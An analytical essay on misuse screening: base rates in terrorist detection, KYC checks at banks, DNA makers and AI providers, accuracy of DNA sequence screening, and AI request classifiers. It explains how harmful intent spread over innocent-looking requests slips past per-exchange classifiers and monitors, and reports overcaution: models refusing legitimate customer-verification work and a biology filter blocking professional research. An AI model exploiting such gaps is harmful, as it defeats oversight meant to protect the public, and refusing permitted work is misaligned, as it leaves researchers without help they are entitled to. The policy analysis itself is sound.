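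The National Research Council came close to the sceptics' position in 2008. It called automated terrorist identification "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of development, and said that nobody should be arrested or searched solely because of a data-mining result. But it saw some use in looking for patterns known from earlier attacks, or for the few ways to attack a particular target. It also described a case of distributed intent, in which each member of a group acquires an unremarkable amount of a chemical and the total is dangerous. A database of who communicates with whom could reveal such groups, but the vast majority of the groups it turned up would be innocent.

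Taipale (2007) answered Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. He accepts the arithmetic. In his own example, a test that is 99.9% accurate, applied to 300 million people, flags 2,997 of 3,000 terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people. But he rejects the assumption that anyone would test the whole population once and treat everyone flagged as a suspect. A sensible system, he says, starts with a group in which terrorists are more common and tests it in several stages.

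Starting from a narrow group greatly reduces the number of innocent people flagged. Suppose the provider in the worked example can pick out 10,000 accounts that include five of the ten dangerous ones. The same detector would then flag four or five plotters and about 100 innocent people, so about one flag in 23 would be right. The other five plotters would never be screened. Jonas and Harper themselves make an exception for data already known to contain many real cases. The disagreement is about whether investigators can find such a group without first having a suspect.

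Taipale thinks programs can often find terrorists by looking for preparatory acts such as identity theft, money transfers and front businesses, which are common enough to provide patterns. But a program trained on identity theft will find identity thieves, very few of whom are terrorists.

Taipale relies partly on a simulation by Jensen and colleagues to show the value of using several stages. They created 1,000 groups of five people, made about 2% of the groups terrorist cells, and linked each person to four others, on average two inside the group and two outside. The first test gave everyone a noisy suspicion score. The second averaged each person's score with those of the people linked to them, so innocent friends usually lowered an innocent person's high score. The second test did better at every threshold.

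The paper acknowledges that the method hardly helps against someone who plots alone, and that it fails if plotters can avoid leaving records of their links. The method also assumes that the first test's mistakes are unrelated to who knows whom. But friends tend to share backgrounds and interests, so a test that wrongly flags one member of a rocket club will probably flag the others, and averaging their scores will seem to confirm the mistake. In the simulation, one person in 50 was a terrorist, a far higher rate than in any real population.

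An additional stage therefore helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence. Doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph.

The European Union's screening of air passengers shows what a real two-stage system can achieve. Computers flag passengers from booking data, and officers must then review each match. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* reports that the European Commission found five out of six of these matches to be wrong. EDRi, a digital rights group, considers this a reason to abandon the system, but one correct match in six is far better than one in 11,000. The system's base rate is much higher because it looks for serious crime as well as terrorism and can use police databases. In 2022, the EU's highest court allowed the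 system to continue within limits that the EDPB's *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025) describes as important.

Screening might also deter or delay plotters it never catches. The National Research Council argues that terrorists who have to abandon a proven method for an untested one are at a significant disadvantage. Taipale adds that avoiding a check can itself give someone away, which is why British forces at roadblocks in Northern Ireland also watched the side roads. But plotters who can easily get what they need elsewhere lose little time, and the innocent people the detector flags gain nothing from its deterrent effect. There is also little public evidence of how often screening has worked in any of these ways. When senators asked whether data mining had prevented attacks, Harper (2007) replied that secrecy around government programmes made it difficult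 to tell which of them used data mining.

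## Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer rules tend to merge three questions. Is the customer a real person with the name they gave? Are they the same person as an earlier customer, perhaps under another account? Is their stated purpose plausible?

A passport is good evidence that a customer is a real person, but no evidence of their purpose. It helps a seller recognise a returning customer only if the seller keeps a record of past customers and compares new ones with it.

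Plotters can hold genuine passports, so passing an identity check barely changes the odds that someone is a plotter. Suppose the AI provider from the previous section, with ten plotters among 10 million accounts, uses a check that 98% of innocent users and 90% of plotters pass. (These rates are invented too.) Passing multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. Failing multiplies them by 0.10/0.02, or 5, which raises them from one in a million to only one in 200,000. If the provider turned away everyone who failed, it would exclude about 200,000 innocent people and one plotter.

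Identity checks help connect separate requests. A seller can add up a customer's orders only if it knows they come from the same customer, and a ban achieves little if the person can return under a new name.

| | Real person? | Same person as before? | Plausible purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Yes | Within one bank | Partly, by comparing later payments with the stated use |
| Ordinary DNA order | Lightly | Within one company | Hardly |
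| DNA order with a sequence of concern | More thoroughly | Within one company | Yes |
| Identity check on an AI account | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| AI access for vetted professionals | Yes | Within one company | Yes |

None of these checks helps with a customer who goes to several companies, like the terrorists who bought from different shops under their real names.

### What banks do and what it costs

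Banks have the most developed procedure. In the United States it goes roughly as follows:

1. The bank identifies the customer by collecting a name, an address, a date of birth and an identification number, such as a tax number.
2. It verifies these details against a document such as a passport, or against credit files and other databases, until it can reasonably believe that it knows who the customer is.
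3. If the customer is a company, the bank finds the people behind it, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% and one person who runs it.
4. It keeps the information current, and looks again when something about the customer changes.

From July 2027, the EU's new rulebook will require banks to update their information on high-risk customers at least once a year and on other customers at least every five years.

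The bank also asks what the account is for. It can rarely disprove the answer at the time, but it can check later payments against it. A café owner who said she would deposit her daily takings will attract attention if she starts sending large sums abroad.

*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, estimated what 11 banks spent in 2018 on complying with the main American law against money laundering. The totals ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. Verifying customers' identities made up 29% of the cost on average, slightly more than reporting suspicious and other activity. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so it doesn't represent all banks, but within it compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Small DNA makers and AI start-ups would probably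 face the same disadvantage, because much of the work of setting up a check is the same however few customers a company has.

### What DNA makers ask

DNA makers check every customer lightly and look harder at the few who order a sequence of concern. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The company verifies identity and basic legitimacy when a customer opens an account, then checks the delivery and payment details for each order. If screening flags the sequence, staff investigate the user and the intended use.

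The American framework of 2024, which the government has been revising since 2025, follows this pattern. The Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* explains what a company must establish before it ships a flagged order. The buyer should need the DNA and belong to a legitimate institution. The institution should legally exist and have a reason to use the DNA, normally because it works in the life sciences. The company should also ask whether the buyer will pass the DNA on to anyone else. Government laboratories get these questions too. When NIST, the US standards agency, ordered DNA in June 2025 for work on detecting smallpox and related viruses, the supplier put it through the additional customer check.

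The customer's purpose is the hardest part to judge. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) worked on standard forms for IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that supports DNA screening. In *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, they report that, according to DNA makers, customers asked to describe their intended use often write just "research purposes". A fuller description may not help much, because a screener who knows one pathogen well may know little about the next. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to judge an order containing sequences from several organisms and came away with more sympathy for professional screeners.

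Screeners therefore look for indirect evidence that a purpose is real, such as publications, grants, or the signature of an institution's biosafety officer. Such evidence is easier to find for a well-known university than for a new company. An early draft of the IBBIS form required a formal sign-off from every established institution, but IBBIS then learned that some highly reputable laboratories, including ones funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no formal approval process. Staff at such laboratories can now offer other evidence, such as that the laboratory is a legal entity and provides biosafety training.

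Resellers are a bigger gap, because a company that makes DNA for a reseller may not know who will use it. Carter and colleagues consider this the least developed part of customer screening.

### Can a language model do the checking?

Searching for publications and staff pages is slow. As of July 2026, no country explicitly required DNA makers to screen customers, according to *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether language models could make the work cheaper.

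The study used 41 profiles of real researchers from around the world, found through publications, patents and news reports, and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Five language models tried to confirm that the customer worked at the stated institution, that the institution worked in the life sciences, that the email address belonged to it, and that neither the customer nor the institution was on a sanctions list. The models also looked for earlier work related to the order. Each model did this once with web search alone and once with access to sanctions and publication databases as well. For comparison, two of the paper's coauthors, who knew the field but were not professional screeners, checked the same customers between them.

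The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the databases, passed 89.8% of the checks on its answers, compared with 79.7% for the humans. The cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, and the time fell from about 16 minutes to two and a half.

The ten-point lead is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the checks concerned how well an answer was sourced. When deciding whether to raise a flag, the model was right 90.2% of the time and the humans 89.0%, too small a difference to be meaningful in a sample this size. Each customer required four such decisions, so if errors were independent, at least one decision would be wrong for about one customer in three.

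The saving is real but applies to only part of the work. About $1.08 of the $1.18 pays for a person to read the model's report and decide what to do. Neither total includes the cost of asking the customer for more documents and checking the reply. Acelas and colleagues cite a British estimate of £73 for checking the customer behind a flagged order, so much of the expense may come from these later steps.

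The test excluded several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they frequently refused, citing biosecurity concerns. All the models tested came out before November 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

The main limitation of the simulated orders is that none of the 41 researchers was known to be lying or planning harm, and a better model would not change that. The system flagged a customer correctly if it noticed, for example, that a university was on a sanctions list or that someone used a private email address. The 90% therefore does not measure what share of dangerous customers the system would catch, and the study provides no evidence about that share. Everyone in the sample also had a public record, because that was how Acelas and colleagues found them. Real customers include students, technicians and companies that have published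 nothing.

The paper reports one small test of deception, with an invented customer whose company resembled a real Belgian biotechnology firm. All ten combinations of model and tools detected most of the warning signs in the profile, but eight attributed the real firm's record to the invented company. Acelas and colleagues recommend leaving the shipping decision to a person and testing the method against trained screeners at DNA companies before relying on it.

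### Identity checks on AI accounts

AI companies adopted identity checks late. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before they could use some advanced models through its programming interface, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Anthropic started asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*.

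Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* currently requires a user to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can ask for this when a user wants certain capabilities or during what it calls routine integrity checks. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them, for instance to review an appeal, but says it does not train its models on them.

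When Anthropic changed its privacy policy to cover these documents, a spokesman said that the change affected only a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). A bank, by contrast, checks everyone before it opens an account. Anthropic's approach spares most people from handing over a passport, but it leaves unflagged accounts unverified. Someone who spreads innocent-looking requests over several accounts will try to keep all of them from being flagged.

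OpenAI deals more directly with people who hold many accounts. Under its *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organisation. The 2025 rule allowed a new one every 90 days. Users who fail the check keep the access they already had, so the rule limits only how many accounts with privileged access a person can hold.

### Wider access for vetted professionals

Providers ask about a customer's purpose mainly when the customer wants help that the provider withholds from the public. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that its Fable 5 model passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. The company acknowledged that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research, and promised trusted researchers a way around the restriction.

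Anthropic now has a verification programme for the life sciences and another for computer security, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only vetted organisations can use. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, applicants to the security programme describe their work, verify their identity and confirm that they have certain security controls. Independent researchers can apply only for the programme's Defense tier.

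OpenAI's conditions for biologists resemble those of a DNA maker. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must also put someone in charge of insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. For security work, *Trusted Access for Cyber* accepts individuals as well as companies and forbids them to share or resell access.

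Banks watch riskier customers more closely after checking them, whereas AI companies sometimes relax their monitoring for customers who pass a stricter check. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of a biology model. OpenAI monitors the everyday tier more strictly than the frontier research tier, which needs a separate approval. Looser monitoring makes sense if the extra vetting removes most of the risk, since a monitor tuned for the public would often interrupt a virologist's work.

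But vetting works poorly against insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have met every condition for access to a biology model, because he could have given his real name and laboratory and a legitimate reason to work with anthrax. OpenAI says in its application form for security professionals that it does not expect such checks to stop all misuse.

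### Who gets shut out

The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have documents that a provider won't accept. Anthropic rejects digital documents and temporary paper ones, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company makes no exceptions.

Scientists outside rich countries have particular trouble passing customer checks. Carter and colleagues report that researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use private email addresses, even when they work at a well-established university. Acelas and colleagues saw the same habit in China, where the models often did not flag such addresses. They count those cases as errors, though a screener who knew the country might call them good judgement. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories covers only American universities, so a laboratory elsewhere needs its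 institution to have a business agreement with the company.

Customers can lose access even after proving who they are. In October 2026 several holders of Russian passports living outside Russia said they had lost access to Claude after verifying their identity, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, where the service is available. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality was the reason, and Anthropic had not publicly addressed the complaints. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed several grounds for a ban after verification, such as opening an account from an unsupported location or being under 18. The current version names only repeated violations of the company's rules or terms.

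OpenAI says that staff cannot override a verification result or give further details about it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on the company's user forum, a security researcher reports being refused after passing the document check. The researcher says that support staff could not escalate the case, and that Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted them at once. This is a single unconfirmed account, but it shows why reviewers need to be able to reopen cases to correct errors.

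### Leaks and borrowed names

Collecting identity documents creates a new target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a customer-service contractor. The users had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. Leaving the documents with a specialist company, as Anthropic does, keeps them separate from the chats, but that company holds documents from many companies' customers.

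An identity check also establishes who opened an account, who may not be the person using it. People lend accounts to colleagues or sell them, and thieves take them over. A provider can ask for another selfie when activity on an account suddenly changes, but this also inconveniences legitimate customers who have bought a new laptop or gone on holiday. Organised groups can obtain accounts in bulk, and a provider needs evidence from account activity to detect them. Identity checks therefore stop careless and impulsive offenders more reliably than well-funded ones.

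### The case for KYC and the case for anonymity

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* argues for checking passports before giving anyone access to a model with dangerous knowledge of biology. The check makes it hard to hold more than one account and lets the police find and prosecute a would-be bioterrorist. Both matter because even a weak monitor can catch someone who makes many requests. If a weapon takes 100 requests and the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. But catching one request ends the project only if the person cannot continue from another account.

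The calculation assumes that harmful requests look at least somewhat suspicious. When intent is spread over many requests, each one may look so ordinary that the monitor flags it no more often than an innocent request, which is 0.1% of the time in Redwood's example. The chance of at least one flag in 100 requests is then only about 10%, the same as for an innocent user who sends 100. KYC makes a flag more useful, but it doesn't make the monitor more likely to flag these requests.

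One argument for anonymity is that some people have good reasons to hide their identity. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about an abortion, a violent husband or a banned political party may not ask if they have to show a passport first. A promise of confidentiality would only partly reassure them, because Anthropic, like other companies, must hand over data when a valid legal order requires it.

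South Korea tried something similar on a large scale in 2007, when it began requiring big websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down the following year, finding that it had not noticeably reduced illegal posts and that users had moved to foreign sites. AI users could move just as easily to providers that don't check identity, or to models on their own computers.

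However, posting insults takes no special access, and people could do it as easily on a foreign website as on a Korean one. Identity checks are easier to justify for services that few people need and that are hard to get elsewhere, such as expert help with dangerous pathogens. Far fewer innocent people then have to show a passport, and most of those who do have an employer who can vouch for them. Requiring identity checks for everyday questions would affect an enormous number of people for a small gain in safety.

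OpenAI and Anthropic broadly follow this division, checking identity for special capabilities and for some accounts that raise concern. This works best against people who need the restricted help. Someone who can assemble a harmful project from everyday questions never has to apply for that help, so they may never have to prove their identity.

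## Screening each order, as DNA makers do

Nearly everyone who buys synthetic DNA orders sequences unrelated to dangerous pathogens, so a DNA maker checks the sequence first and questions only the few customers whose orders it flags.

### From order to shipment

Suppose a university laboratory orders part of a gene from a regulated virus to test a vaccine. The supplier's software compares each stretch of the order with databases of known sequences. It also translates the DNA into the proteins it could produce and compares those, because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein.

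The US guidance of 2010 recommended a method called best match. The software finds the known sequences most similar to a stretch x and flags x if a regulated organism matches it better than any unregulated one does:

flag x if max s(x, r) > max s(x, u)

Here, s is the percentage of the two sequences that is identical, r ranges over sequences from regulated organisms, and u ranges over all others. According to Epstein and colleagues, some commenters wanted the software to report every organism above a set degree of similarity. The government declined, partly because experts would have had to review many more matches.

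The software flags the laboratory's order, and a specialist looks at the match. Under the protocol that five large suppliers adopted in 2009, the specialist can accept the order, accept it subject to further checks on the customer, or reject it. This laboratory passes the customer check by showing that it works on vaccines, and gets its DNA. If its answers had worried the supplier, the supplier could have refused the order and contacted the FBI without having to prove that anyone meant harm. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, it is the government's job to find out whether a bad actor is behind a suspicious order.

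The flag in this example was correct, because the sequence came from a regulated virus, but the customer was innocent. The flag would count as a success in published error rates for DNA screening, because those rates measure how well software recognises dangerous sequences and don't cover how well anyone identifies dangerous customers.

### Why harmless genes get flagged

Dangerous and harmless organisms share a lot of DNA because they share ancestors. Nearly all bacteria need housekeeping genes, such as those for digesting sugar and building proteins, and these can be almost identical in a dangerous bacterium and a harmless relative. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* that even in the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, most genes have little or nothing to do with what makes them dangerous.

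A supplier that flags everything found only in regulated organisms will therefore flag many harmless genes, but flagging only the genes responsible for disease requires knowing what each gene does, and often nobody knows. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would help cause disease. The US guidance of 2010 and 2023 covered all sequences unique to regulated organisms, while the final framework of September 2024 covered only those known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Suppliers could also exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

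Specialists disagree about which genes count as contributing to harm. Some genes do damage directly, for instance by producing a toxin. Disabling others merely weakens the microbe, which may show only that it needs them to function normally. Some databases list both kinds as "virulence factors".

Screening tools also disagree about family relationships. Alexanian and colleagues found that tools split over whether one little-known virus was risky because it is related to a dangerous one. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, in which a tool cleared a bacterial fragment because it had found exact matches in unclassified bacteria that nobody regulates. A different classification system places those bacteria in a regulated species, so clearing the fragment and flagging it were both defensible.

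Many genes are too poorly understood for anyone to judge whether they are dangerous. Alexanian and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since a gene that experts don't understand is generally hard to misuse. But that reassurance lasts only as long as experts don't understand the gene. Able, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, want screening to rely increasingly on predictions of what a sequence does, though they acknowledge that the field still lacks standard definitions of dangerous functions and good ways to test such predictions.

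### How often the software is wrong

Suppliers publish little about their false alarms. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reported in September 2024 that screening flags about 5% of synthetic DNA orders and that reviewing one flag can take several hours. At that rate, a company with 2,000 orders a week would have 100 flags to review. If each took three hours, the company would need seven or eight full-time specialists.

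The cost of expert review matters more as DNA gets cheaper, because experts' time does not get cheaper with it, and a supplier that skips the review can charge less. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, which examines comments that companies and others sent to the US health department, reports that many commenters named the manual review of false positives as the greatest cost of screening.

Averaged over all orders, checking customers seems to cost less than reviewing sequences. In July 2026 Acelas and colleagues cited an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for establishing that customers are legitimate. That is consistent with the £73 estimate for checking a single flagged customer if about one order in 77 leads to such a check. This would mean that reviewers clear most flags by looking at the sequence alone, but that is an inference, and the two estimates may rest on different assumptions.

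Shared test sets of sequences give a better idea of the software's accuracy. An industry group made a small prototype set between March and September 2023, using three groups of regulated organisms. Four developers ran the sequences through their tools and discussed the conflicting results. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* attributes much of the disagreement to unclear wording in the regulations, made worse by gaps in the science.

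The US standards agency NIST then built a test set of 999 short fragments. It took 499 from disease-related genes found only in regulated organisms and 500 from bacteria and viruses not known to cause disease. Four developers ran their own tools on the unlabelled fragments, and NIST ran two more. In the results, published in June 2025, every tool detected at least 95% of the concerning fragments and classified at least 97% of all fragments correctly, according to Laird and colleagues. All six tools agreed with NIST on 923 fragments, and a majority vote among them classified every fragment correctly.

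Of the remaining 76 fragments, 43 were concerning ones that one or two tools missed, and 33 were harmless ones that one or two tools flagged. Averaged over the six tools, recall was about 98.5% and the false-positive rate was about 1.1%. More than half of the wrongly flagged fragments came from a harmless, widely used laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has dangerous relatives. The one harmless fragment that two tools flagged came from a gene for an enzyme that helps cells get energy from food.

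Even with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, most flags would be false alarms. Suppose that one order in 1,000 contains a sequence of concern (an invented figure) and that the tools do as well on whole orders as on fragments. Out of 100,000 orders, they would flag about 98 of the 100 concerning ones and about 1,100 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 12 would be correct. The tools might well do worse on whole orders, because a long order contains many fragments and a single wrong match would flag it.

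NIST also chose sequences it considered clear cases, because it wanted to know whether the tools met a basic standard. Alexanian and colleagues published a harder test in June 2026, using about 1.1 million sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, their unregulated relatives, common laboratory organisms and engineered DNA. The four tools tested agreed on 80.5% of the sequences and gave contradictory results on 4.4%. For the remaining 15% or so, no tool flagged the sequence, but too few could confidently clear it.

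Agreement was much lower, at 52.8%, for sequences from regulated organisms and toxins, where it matters most. The tools directly contradicted each other on 8.5% of these sequences. The definition of agreement was also fairly generous, because a sequence that one tool flagged counted as agreed if no other tool cleared it, even if the other three were undecided. The paper acknowledges that the tools can also agree and all be wrong.

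The industry group behind the test set has been writing common rules to settle the disputes. Version 1.0 of the rules reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% for regulated viruses, but by only 10.7% overall, and it doesn't yet cover the most dangerous bacteria. The NIST test suggests that such work helps. An older version of one tool flagged too many harmless fragments, but after its developer conferred with the other developers, a new version did about as well as the other tools.

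Even good screening software works only if suppliers use it properly, and independent testers have found gaps at many suppliers. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that proteins designed with AI had exposed a weakness in the software. An update has since reduced that weakness.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They also want suppliers and governments to disclose little enough that a bad actor cannot tell which companies might let an order through. That is sensible, but honest customers won't be able to tell either, so public embarrassment won't do much to make the worst suppliers improve, and somebody with access to the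 test results will have to.

### From voluntary codes to the 2026 policy

For years nobody had that power, and DNA makers wrote the first common rules themselves. In 2009 they disagreed over how much checking they could afford. A group of German companies proposed that an expert examine the closest match for each order. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, responded with a cheaper plan in which software would compare orders with a fixed list, without human review. Critics objected that this would catch fewer dangerous orders, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months. In November they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required expert review.

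The US health department published its own voluntary guidance in October 2010, and most suppliers seem to have followed it. An advisory board had suggested in 2006 that the government give research money only to scientists who bought from suppliers that screened orders. The government did not adopt the idea until 2024, when the White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the framework, suppliers only had to declare that they complied.

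The funding requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Condition of federal research funding | Condition of federal research funding |
| Who checks the screening | Nobody | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST tests and verifies screeners |
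| Who reports concerns | Suppliers | Suppliers | Screeners and suppliers |
| How long suppliers keep records | 8 years | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must send its orders through a NIST-verified screener, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The rules take effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027.

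The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The penalties are severe. A violation can cost a researcher their funding at once and bar them from federal money for up to five years, and it can count against their whole institution, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that campaigns for such rules.)

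NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the procedure for identifying them, and will test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. The official list addresses the disagreements between tools, since suppliers will no longer have to guess what the government considers dangerous, but a mistake in it will affect every approved supplier at once.

Suppliers used to report an order only if their own inquiries left them suspicious. Under the new reporting duty, screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If they report every match the software finds, and the 5% figure from 2024 still holds, the FBI would hear about one order in twenty, nearly all of them from innocent scientists. NIST has yet to set the procedures, and the number of reports about innocent scientists will depend largely on whether a specialist reviews each match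 before it is reported.

It is also unclear whether NIST can do all this. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time, according to *Science* coverage relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026). The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

The policy's largest gap is that it binds only buyers with federal money. A company or private individual without it can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. In July 2026, *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reported that an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens gets no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both kinds of buyer may find it simpler to screen everybody, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes they will. But a supplier with only private customers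 has little reason to pay for screening, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to be using federal money.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in January 2026. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027.

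Foreign suppliers would have to comply with a law covering the whole American market if they wanted to sell there, according to Mehta and Hopkins, who estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024. The European Union's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would require screening throughout the EU, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. According to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), many suppliers elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries, face no explicit requirement to screen.

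### AI classifiers that judge one exchange

AI providers screen requests in a broadly similar way. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, estimates whether a user's question and the model's answer are about a forbidden subject. Like DNA screening software, it can identify the material correctly but misjudge the person making the request.

Anthropic has published false-refusal figures for its classifiers. The version it described in January 2025 increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary traffic. In January 2026, the company reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a newer system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. This system first runs a check that takes little computation on every exchange, then sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more. DNA makers similarly save money by having software select the orders that a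 specialist will read.

The classifier's 0.05% is a hundredth of the 5% of DNA orders that screening flags, but the comparison makes the classifier look better than it is. Flagged DNA orders usually ship after some delay, whereas the 0.05% are refused. AI providers also handle far more exchanges than DNA makers handle orders. A provider handling 100 million exchanges a day would refuse 50,000 of them, too many for any company to have experts spend several hours on each.

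An average over all traffic also hides who gets refused. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may never trigger the classifier, while a biologist may trigger it every day. To judge the burden, one would need the false-refusal rate among biologists. DNA makers face a similar problem, but they can clear a well-known virology laboratory once and then process its later orders more quickly.

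In August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed biology questions to a weaker model, which is a softer response than refusal. A student with an ordinary question about viruses probably still gets a good answer, so a false alarm does much less harm than a refusal would. The provider can therefore flag more questions. DNA makers have no similar option, because they can't fill an order with a slightly weaker version of the gene.

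But when a false alarm does little harm, a provider may be tempted to flag too much. Fable's filter was broad enough to make the model unusable for professional biologists. Diverting requests to a weaker model also protects the public only to the extent that the weaker model is less useful for harm. Someone collecting everyday facts for a harmful project might not notice the difference.

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can catch a person who asks outright for something dangerous, and it slows a dangerous project if the person has to avoid every question that looks suspicious. But when harmful intent is spread over questions that all look innocent, even a perfect classifier of single exchanges would correctly clear each one. Screening DNA orders one at a time has the same limit, so the 2024 framework also planned for suppliers to compare a customer's orders with each other.

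### The case for screening the physical order

The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (June 2026) asks legislators to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for the equipment that makes them. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, the signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

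According to the letter, scientists published ways to rebuild viruses from pieces of DNA more than two decades ago. Since then, experts have seen DNA orders as a point in the supply chain where a bad actor could do outsized harm. Mehta and Hopkins make the same argument about AI, which they believe can now help with nearly every step towards a biological weapon. However much help a plotter gets with the design, the sequence still has to be turned into physical material, and a supplier can intervene at that stage.

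The argument is strong because the supplier does not need to know where the plan came from. A plotter might have used a chatbot with good safeguards, a model running on a home computer or a library book, and the order would still contain the sequence. There are also far fewer DNA makers than places to find information, so a law can cover most of them.

If a dangerous order gets through screening, investigators can use records to find out who bought the DNA. The prospect of being traced might also deter some buyers, although it will have little effect on someone who doesn't expect to survive or to be identified.

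AI companies stood to gain from the letter, since DNA makers would bear most of the cost and reliable screening would make it easier for AI companies to justify answering more questions about biology. That is no reason to reject the letter's argument. Manufacturers that already screen also signed, and they stand to gain because they currently compete with companies that save money by not screening.

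How much protection screening would provide depends on how many other ways to obtain a dangerous microbe remain. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that researchers can alter existing DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. She also worries about benchtop machines already in laboratories, since the November policy covers only new ones and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. An insider could also take a dangerous microbe from a freezer, as the FBI believes happened with the anthrax letters. Gronvall considers screening necessary, but would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

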